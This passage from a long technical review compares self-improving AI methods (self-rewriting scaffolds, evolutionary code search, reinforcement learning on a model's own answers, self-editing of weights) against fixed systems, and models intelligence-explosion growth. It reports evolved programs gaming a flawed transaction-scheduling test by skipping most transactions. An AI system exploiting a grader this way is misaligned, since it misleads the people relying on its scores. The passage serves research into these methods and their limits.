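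Wang and colleagues found the opposite in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, rewriting the scaffold for each game scored 80% higher than revising attempts with a fixed scaffold on the same budget. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. They suggest that the games suit this method because the agents start with plenty of room to improve, meet unfamiliar rules and get detailed feedback as they play. A terminal task graded only as pass or fail gives the improver much less information about what to change.

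### Twenty dollars a problem

Evolutionary program search uses the same loop as the self-rewriting agents, but applies it to a solution rather than to the agent doing the searching. If the loop adds little beyond repeated sampling, an agent that applies it to its own code may gain less from it than readers might infer from the final scores.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, or placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. Each method had $20 per problem and used models from the same family. The simpler method sampled programs from the model independently and kept the best. The other generated 20 programs per round, showed the model three random programs that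 had run successfully before generating the next 20, and restarted after ten rounds. Neither method used scores to choose programs for the model to build on.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's more complicated selection brought no clear advantage at this budget, but ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so these counts don't prove that the simple methods are better.

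Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. In one of the nine problems, the goal is to find the lowest upper limit on a constant that relates a function to its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Mathematicians had built candidate functions from the first four terms of a series and reached a limit of 0.3523. All the search methods lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them. The extra terms made better functions available, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

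Here people changed the formulation, while the search systems worked within the one they had. A self-improving system that could make such changes itself might gain much more than one that only refines its search. But it would again need a reliable evaluator, to check that the new formulation still answered the original question.

Expert advice in the prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains such advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because its writers had aimed it at ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. If a comparison gives each system a different prompt, readers can therefore credit a better search for gains that came from human knowledge.

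Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for better scaffolds, which is closer to self-improvement. Each method designed a scaffold using competition mathematics problems from 2024, and the researchers tested it on problems from 2025. All of these scaffolds did worse than a fixed one that ran the model on each problem five or ten times and took the most common answer. Each search had scored its scaffolds on only 90 attempts, so it often chose one that had scored well by luck. When the independent sampler rechecked its most promising scaffolds on more attempts, it found one about as good as the ten-answer vote.

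El and colleagues found something similar when they varied which earlier designs they showed their designing model. When they showed it all its earlier designs, the agents it produced averaged 52.2% on test questions. The average was 55.9% when they showed it only the original human-made agents, so that it couldn't learn from its own work, and 55.2% when they showed it only the best designs so far.

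### Rankings that change with the budget

The result of a matched comparison at one budget may not hold at another. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. This let them calculate how well each strategy would do with any smaller number of runs or steps. One strategy, EvoX, also revises its own rule for choosing parents, so part of its improver changes as it works.

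The table shows the expected scores, in thousandths, for planning the cheapest way to send data between cloud data centres. Higher scores are better.

| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX, the strategy with the changing improver, does worst on average but ranks first when each strategy is run 40 times and only its best result is kept. It is therefore a good choice only for researchers who can run it many times.

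More steps did not always help. On a task of scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve did best with runs of 40 steps, so the remaining 160 steps were wasted. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, the best plan was four runs of 196 steps for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 steps for OpenEvolve. Oved and colleagues had to run the full experiment to find these plans, and they say that predicting them remains an open problem.

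Extra runs also gave the strategies more chances to exploit a flawed test. The transaction scheduling test checked the order of the scheduled transactions but not whether any were missing. AdaEvolve's best program scored more than four times as high as any other because it scheduled only one transaction out of 100. OpenEvolve's best program skipped about 45 transactions in one of its three workloads, and EvoX's best program, which scheduled every transaction, came last.

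A final score also doesn't show how early a method reached it. *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded the best score reached at every point up to a fixed spending limit of $0.50 to $2. Its method, in which an expensive model suggests strategies and a cheap one writes the code, did best on this measure in nine of ten mathematical and computing tasks. The methods it was compared with were also all evolutionary, so the result shows that evolution can be cheaper, but not that it is better than repeated sampling.

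### When evolution beats plain prompting

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, found a clearer advantage for evolution. They wanted short programs that divide a 5G network's capacity among four services with guaranteed speeds and leave the rest for ordinary traffic. Signal quality keeps changing, and the network can't meet all four guarantees at once.

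Each search had 64 proposals from the same model. In plain prompting, the model wrote 64 independent programs, and the best one was kept. In evolution, it wrote 16 independent programs, then used the other 48 proposals to change the best programs so far, with a report on how each had performed. After ten runs of each method, the winning programs were tested on 200 new simulations. On the scale below, 0% is the performance of a simple fixed rule, and 100% is that of a policy that always knows the current signal quality. The other programs receive this information one step late.

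| Program | Gain on new simulations |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple fixed rule | 51.0% |
| Expert's hand-written rule | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Evolution from scratch gained about twice as much as plain prompting, but the runs varied widely, and the difference was only about two standard errors. The methods also got the same number of proposals, not the same number of tokens, and each request to change a program included that program and its results, which added tokens. Still, the result is evidence that feedback can help more than extra independent attempts. Feedback may have helped here because the first drafts were far from the best possible program and the reports showed which services were missing their targets. In many of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, by contrast,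 every method came close to the same limit.

The starting point mattered more than the choice between evolution and prompting. Evolution improved the expert's rule by six points, but searches that started from scratch ended up well below the expert. The searches also left some errors that a person could find by reading the code. One evolved program overestimated the network's speed in good conditions by a factor of five. Correcting one number raised its score in the original simulations from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than the average for any of the searches.

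### Are short streams unfair to self-improvement?

The repository chains in *The RSI Tax* gave agents little time to benefit from what they learned. Agents that updated every four tasks could last update after task 12 of 15, so that update could help with three tasks at most. Under the break-even rule, almost no expensive improvement is worth starting that late. The improvers from *Hyperagents* would also have looked wasteful on a stream this short. The terminal stream was longer, but its 89 tasks had little in common, so a lesson from one might not apply to the next.

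The objection is fair as far as it concerns the tokens used to find a single good improvement. A company that handles a million similar tasks a year could save the 578 million tokens Meta-Harness used within weeks, even at the slowest of the rates above, provided it stopped updating. Zhang and colleagues say that repeated reuse may justify using more tokens at the start, and they did not test any method for automatically deciding when an update is worth making.

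A longer stream doesn't help an agent that keeps using improvement tokens at the same rate. Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI all used more improvement tokens per task token on the 89-task stream than on the 15-task chains. The tasks also differed, so length may not be the cause, but the ratio showed no sign of falling as the agents gained experience. A longer stream also doesn't help an agent that costs more per correct answer than the one it replaces, as in two of El and colleagues' four cases.

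The simple methods would also benefit from more time. A longer stream would give the note-keeping agent more failures to learn from, at almost no extra cost. The 2,048-token limit on its note might become a disadvantage, because the agent would eventually have to drop some lessons to add others, while a scaffold or a collection of skills can keep growing. If the more elaborate agents kept improving after the note was full, they could overtake it on accuracy by enough to justify their cost. Neither stream was long enough to test this.

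## Training a model on its own output against giving the fixed model more time

The self-improving agents above kept a frozen model and changed the notes or code around it. A system can also change the model itself, by training it on its own answers. Most methods repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each practice problem.
2. An evaluator marks them.
3. A training update makes the accepted answers more likely and, in many versions, the rejected ones less likely.
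4. The updated model answers the next batch of problems.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method for mathematics and programming, the evaluator is an automatic check. It compares a final number with the known answer or runs a program's tests. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that GRPO, a popular algorithm, uses to turn marks into updates. Each answer has a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in the update is

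(its reward − the average reward for that problem) ÷ the standard deviation of those rewards.

If one of the eight answers is right, its weight is about 2.65, and each wrong answer's weight is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The fixed system draws more answers from the unchanged model and, for a fair comparison, has access to the same known answers and tests.

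### Why judging has to be easier than producing

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers right, and an evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 right and 95 wrong, so 32% of the accepted answers are right. A model that learned to imitate them exactly would be right 32% of the time. Repeating the process would raise this to 81% and then 97%. But if the evaluator accepted right and wrong answers equally often, only 5% of the accepted answers would be right, and training on them would not improve the model.

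The evaluator can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to check the factors of a large number than to find them.

A model can sometimes evaluate its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that language models are often better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Suppose, for example, that a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses equally among three continuations, but after B there is only one. A program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with A and produce an answer with probability 20%, although the answer starting with B has probability 40%. Comparing the probabilities of these two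 answers is easy once they are written out, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues argue that training a model on its own judgements makes its existing knowledge easier to reach, which they call "sharpening". The training cannot give the model new information, but it moves probability towards answers that the model already rates highly, so the model can produce in one attempt an answer that used to take many.

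In the simplest method, the model writes 50 answers to each question and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Fine-tuning on those answers then stores the result of the search in the weights. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, by 19% relative to its usual single answer. The gain was 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on school mathematics. These figures are for the best checkpoint (saved version) from each training run, so they probably overstate somewhat the gains a user would get.

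Probability is a crude measure of an answer's quality. Short answers tend to score higher, and a model is more often wrong when it skips its reasoning to keep an answer short. In some tests, choosing from more answers therefore lowered accuracy. Later work on reasoning has mostly used outside checks instead.

Huang and colleagues also proved a limit. For methods that learn only by drawing answers and reading off their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

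the average of 1 ÷ (the starting model's probability of its best answer).

The average is 20 if that probability is one in 20, and a billion if it is one in a billion, in which case self-training fails for the same reason as repeated sampling. However, they found that in some idealised models, where one answer gives information about others, reinforcement learning can avoid this dependence on the probability by deliberately exploring unfamiliar answers.

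### A problem solved one time in twenty

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For a model that solves a problem 5% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
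| 100 | 99.4% |

With a reliable check, the frozen model needs 20 attempts on average. Suppose training raises its success rate to 50%, so that it needs only two. If the training used as much computing as a million attempts, it pays for itself after

1,000,000 ÷ (20 − 2) ≈ 55,600 problems.

Further training that raises the success rate from 50% to 100% could save only one more attempt per problem. Most of the saving therefore comes early, and a long training run can use far more compute than its last improvements save. If each check takes as much compute as an attempt, training saves twice as much per problem and makes up for the compute it used after about 27,800 problems.

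Training also helps when nobody can check the answers in use. The fixed model can still write 20 answers, but it can't identify the right one, and choosing the most common answer fails if one wrong answer appears more often than the right one. The trained model needed its answers checked only during training, and it is right half the time on its first attempt.

This calculation assumes that every problem has a 5% success rate. An average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts don't help. Real models fall between these extremes, so researchers have to measure pass@*k* at large *k* instead of calculating it from the average.

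### When the untrained model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Other tests covered programming and problems with pictures. The models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

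In one experiment they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, but it also put some problems out of reach. Both can happen at once. Suppose a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 10.5% to 40%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

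Training also took many attempts. Each step used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so 450 steps produced 460,800 answers, enough for the untrained model to try each of the 821 test problems 561 times. Repeated sampling would have been the better use of computing for someone who had only those problems to solve and could check the answers, but training would have been better for someone who had millions of similar problems or no way to check answers.

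More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the untrained model's problems and 23 of the trained model's, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, though, the trained model solved one that the untrained model had missed.

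The loss also depends on how the model is trained. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 821 test problems. At 256 attempts, models trained with three of the algorithms matched the untrained model or scored slightly above it, the best at 69.7%. The clear losses in the table came with longer training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger-scale training would eventually outperform the untrained model.

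### Can self-training reach new problems?

*ProRL* (2025) claimed that prolonged reinforcement learning does add new abilities. But when Yue and colleagues trained for longer, coverage (the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts) fell, so longer training cannot be enough by itself. Later work has looked at the choice of training problems.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain the loss of coverage by asking how much pass@*k* rises when *p* rises slightly. The answer is

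*k*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>,

which is close to zero for large *k* unless *p* is very small. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem makes the right answer come sooner, but it cannot noticeably raise pass@256. It can still lower the model's chances elsewhere by concentrating probability on a few favourite lines of reasoning.

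Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems could no longer be solved, so the fall in the total hid the gains.

Chen and colleagues then tried updating the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. Such problems give GRPO no training signal, but their method penalises each wrong answer, which shifts probability to answers the model has not tried. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on harder tests. Their full method gives the most weight to unsolved problems and drops those the model often solves. The table compares the full method with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm.

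| Test | One attempt: untrained | One attempt: full method | 256 attempts: untrained | 256 attempts: REINFORCE | 256 attempts: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The full method therefore improved single answers without the usual loss of coverage. The evidence that it increased coverage is weaker. Three of the four tests show almost no change at 256 attempts, and the ten-point rise on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. Luck also affects such counts, since a problem that a model solves on average once in 256 attempts will go unsolved in 37% of batches of that size.

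Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding outside help. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit and gave it worked solutions from a teacher, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points compared with the untrained models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions are hints in the sense used earlier, so this gain doesn't show what a model can do with its own answers alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded coverage, but reinforcement learning did not.

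Bangera and Gupta's small study from late 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, supports the sharpening account. It examined 13 versions of a model with one billion parameters, saved during reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. The second rise matches a change from 121 to 124 problems out of 128. Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple detectors to find traces of those errors in its internal activity. The detectors worked about equally well throughout, so training had not made the model represent such errors more clearly. But a model could learn a new way to solve a problem without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

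By late 2026, the strict claim that reinforcement learning can only reduce the range of problems a model can solve had become hard to defend. The main proven benefit of reinforcement learning was still that the model needed less computation per answer. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than the leading ones.

Part of the dispute is also about what to call a new ability. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve anything even before this training, much as Levin's search eventually finds any program. If training raises the chance of a right answer from one in a billion to one in ten, that can be called sharpening, since the answer was already possible, but it is a new ability for anyone who can make only a limited number of attempts.

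### AlphaZero

Board games provide the best-known case of a self-trained system overtaking a fixed program. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used its output to look ahead. The search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, so training the network to predict the search's choice and the game's result improved the network, and the next search started from the improved version.

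This resembles sharpening, because training stores the results of search in the weights. But each new network made the search stronger, so the process could go far beyond what search with the original random network would have found. The rules also determined without error who had won.

David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero passed Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. After nine hours, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. The training was quick only because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, generated games in parallel. They ran for a total of 45,000 chip-hours, the same as 11,250 hours on the four-chip machine AlphaZero used in the match. At their peak rate of 92 trillion operations a second, the chips performed at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

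Stockfish did not get extra thinking time equivalent to the computation used to train DeepMind's network, so the match compares only the finished players. However, DeepMind could use the trained network in any number of games.

Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models don't improve in the same open-ended way. A language model can write far more possible answers than a game has legal moves. It also starts from what it learned in its original training, and most attempts that stray far from that training are nonsense and earn no reward. A third difference is that AlphaZero's opponent improved whenever AlphaZero did, whereas a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves. In Chen and colleagues' standard training run, the share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

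### The exchange rate between training and search

Andy Jones measured how training can replace search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two edges of the board. A player trained with ten times as much computing needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength, and this held until there was almost no search left to remove.

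Whether that is a good trade depends on how many games the player will play. Suppose its training used as much computing as it now uses for search in 1,000 games. Increasing the training tenfold takes as much extra computing as the search in another 9,000 games. It also cuts the search in each game by fourteen-fifteenths, so it saves computing overall after about 9,600 games. A second tenfold increase takes as much extra computing as 90,000 games of search at the original level. It can cut only fourteen-fifteenths of the one-fifteenth that remains, so it saves computing overall after about 1.45 million games.

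Each tenfold increase in training therefore needs 150 times as many games as the one before. A system should use more of its compute for search if it plays a few important games, and for training if it plays millions. The rate of 10 to 15 is specific to Hex, so the rate for language models has to be measured separately.

### When self-training makes a model worse

A model that learns from its own answers without any selection tends to lose rare ones. Suppose it gives a particular answer 1% of the time and learns from 100 samples. The chance that this answer is missing from the samples is 37%. If it is missing, a new model that copies the samples exactly will never give it. Later rounds cannot bring that answer back and may lose other rare ones.

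Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *Nature* in 2024 and called it "model collapse". They repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, and the models' output first lost rare cases and then became less and less like the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse if each round added its output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

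An evaluator that removes wrong answers does not prevent the loss of variety, because it may keep accepting the same few solutions. Researchers studied this form of degradation in 2025 and 2026. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through its training problems, Chen and colleagues' model improved from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt, averaged over two tests, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. The last three-quarters of the training barely improved single attempts and made the model less useful to anyone able to check many answers.

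Stopping training early can recover some of the lost coverage. With a variant of the algorithm that puts less weight on right answers, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the untrained model's 80.9%. But it lowered the single-attempt result from 38.9% to 36.0%. Leaving out problems that the model already solves nearly every time also helped. Yue and colleagues got slightly better coverage by drawing 32 answers to each practice problem instead of eight, which uses more computing per step. A penalty for moving too far from the original model lowered coverage in their test. Making the trained model's choices more random raised coverage slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had many attempts.

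A flaw in the evaluator does more damage the longer training continues. Take the evaluator from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and add one wrong answer that it always accepts. Suppose the model starts by giving the right answer 5% of the time and this wrong answer 1% of the time. If each new model copies the accepted answers exactly, accuracy rises to 77% after three rounds. Then it falls, because the evaluator accepts this wrong answer slightly more often than the right one, and after 16 rounds the wrong answer is more common than the right one. The evaluator's acceptance rate rises throughout, so only a separate test would show when to stop.

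*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists the quality of feedback among the main constraints on self-improvement. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI developers who run out of good human-written data may be able to train on data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This differs from a model rereading its own answers, because a failed experiment or a crashed program gives the model new information.

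### Editing the weights without training

Training changes billions of weights through many small automatic updates. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model chose the changes itself. In each session, it received its marked answers to practice problems, wrote code to read and alter a copy of its weights, and tested the altered copy against the original. The software blocked every standard training method. After a final test on reserved problems, the model could submit its edit or withdraw it.

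The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edited model needs no extra computing per answer, and each of the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics chip. Smaller models from the same family failed. One with two billion parameters made no edit, and one with nine billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

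The 27-billion-parameter model could also repair damage to a copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in the copy with random noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values without seeing the originals. The repaired copy solved 33% of the mathematics problems and recovered 83% of its original accuracy on tests with images, which the model had not used in the repair.

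The original model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edits made this less common, which seems to account for part of the improvement on undamaged weights. A strong fixed baseline would therefore be the original model with a simple rule that restarts an answer when it begins to loop. Such a rule might recover much of the gain without changing the weights.

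Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose over eight sessions and never fell. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, so the rise came from only three edits. Three unrelated improvements would arrive in increasing order by chance one time in six. Every session also started from the original weights, and the unedited model made every edit, so no edit could make the next one easier to find.

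## Whether improvements speed up later improvements

After each improvement, a self-improving system does more research in the same time, but the next improvement takes more research because the system has already found the easiest ones. Progress speeds up only if the system's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate when improvements speed up later ones in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need 3 months for the first of these and four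 researchers need 4.5 months for the second. Progress is slowing down, since the original doubling took two months. If the same two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they need 1.5 months and a little over one month, and if the pattern continues, the whole endless series of doublings fits into eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the one before in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers grows by a smaller factor than the number of researchers, which doubles each time.

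### The growth equation

Economists describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain the growth of technology:

yearly gain in *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>.

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace.

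The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is 2, the amount they add each year halves whenever efficiency doubles.

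So with a constant number of human researchers and any β above 0, percentage growth keeps falling. Automation changes this because better software then supplies more research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *C*, research effort is *C* × *A*, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

yearly gain in *A* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

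Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The usual way to express this condition is through the returns parameter,

*r* = λ/β.

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, when both grow steadily. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the example with the papers, *r* is about 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one. Buying more computers raises *C* and shortens every doubling, but it doesn't change *r*.

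### Three cases

If researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*−1</sup> times as long as the one before. This factor is 2 at *r* = 0.5, 1 at *r* = 1, and about 0.71 at *r* = 2. The table shows how many years the system needs to reach a given multiple of its starting efficiency if the first doubling takes one year.

| Multiple of starting efficiency | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
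|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2.21 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 3.31 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 3.41 |

At *r* = 2, the doubling times add up to

1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … ≈ 3.4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so efficiency in the equation goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a general upper limit on the date for growth of this kind, which in this case is also 3.4 years. In practice, something the equation leaves out would stop the growth before then.

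An *r* above 1 does not guarantee rapid progress. At *r* = 1.05, the doubling times still have a finite sum of about 31 years. Duplicated work also slows progress. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the total rises from 3.4 years to 6.3.

### The fixed rival at *r* = 0.5

At *r* = 0.5, the system gains the same amount of efficiency every year. After one year it is twice as efficient as it was at the start, after two years three times, and after ten years eleven times. Diminishing returns this strong prevent an explosion, but growth never stops, so the system eventually overtakes any fixed one. If the fixed system started out 100 times as efficient, catching up would take 99 years, compared with 6.6 years at *r* = 1 and 3.1 years at *r* = 2.

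If both systems start equal, *r* has little effect on when the self-improving one overtakes the fixed one. Suppose they have the same computers, and the self-improving system uses half its computing for research and half for tasks. If its first doubling takes a year, its total output catches up with the fixed system's after 2.0 years at *r* = 0.5, 1.8 years at *r* = 1 and 1.7 years at *r* = 2. Even at *r* = 0.1, where each doubling takes 512 times as long as the one before, it catches up after about 2.6 years.

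Break-even depends on the speed of the first doubling or so. If the first doubling took ten years instead of one, all four break-even times would be ten times as long. The value of *r* matters more afterwards. Five years in, the self-improving system does tasks 1.2 times as fast as the fixed one at *r* = 0.1, 3 times as fast at *r* = 0.5 and 16 times as fast at *r* = 1. At *r* = 2, the equation has already broken down.

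Growth continues forever at low values of *r* because of the form of the equation. Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that diminishing returns in a power law can slow growth but never stop it, whereas more flexible equations can easily have a ceiling. If the self-improving system has a ceiling, as in the earlier example of shrinking gains, a fixed system above that ceiling stays ahead forever.

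### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every year, *r* is 2. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI made such estimates for several fields. Forethought reports these central values:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimising under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
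| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |

The estimate of *r* for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 5th to 95th percentile range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before if *r* is 0.8, and a third less time if it is 2.4, so the data are compatible with both a slowdown and an explosion. For language models, Forethought mentions only a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI, in which *r* was at least as high as for image recognition.

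Forethought's own rough estimate of *r* for algorithms in general is about 4, because the median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year while the numbers of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7%. Efficiency figures also leave out some software progress. Better fine-tuning and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training, and some advances give AI new abilities instead of making existing ones more efficient. Eth and Davidson thought each of these omissions might double *r*, and their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4.

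They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and an AI system confined to a fixed stock of computers would not. Much of the dispute over a fast takeoff is about how large this correction should be. The new range spans all the cases in the table above, so it allows for either a steady slowdown or a singularity within a few years.

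The data have other weaknesses. The estimate for image recognition measures effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their ability. It also measures the computing needed to train a system, while the equation concerns how many AI researchers a computer can run. Past researchers may have found easy ideas each time they moved to a larger scale of computing, and these would run out if the scale stayed the same. The value of *r* also changes. It must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, so an *r* above 1 today may have dropped below 1 by the time AI can do all the research.

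Fast progress is also easy to mistake for accelerating progress. Forethought expects that full automation would add so many AI researchers that the doubling time of software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months. That would be a single jump in pace, and it could happen at any value of *r*. If the first doubling then took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in less than a year, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

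### A loop with weaker links

In the growth equation, software that is twice as efficient does exactly twice as much research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop that assumption and split the feedback into three parts. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or computing, if

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1.

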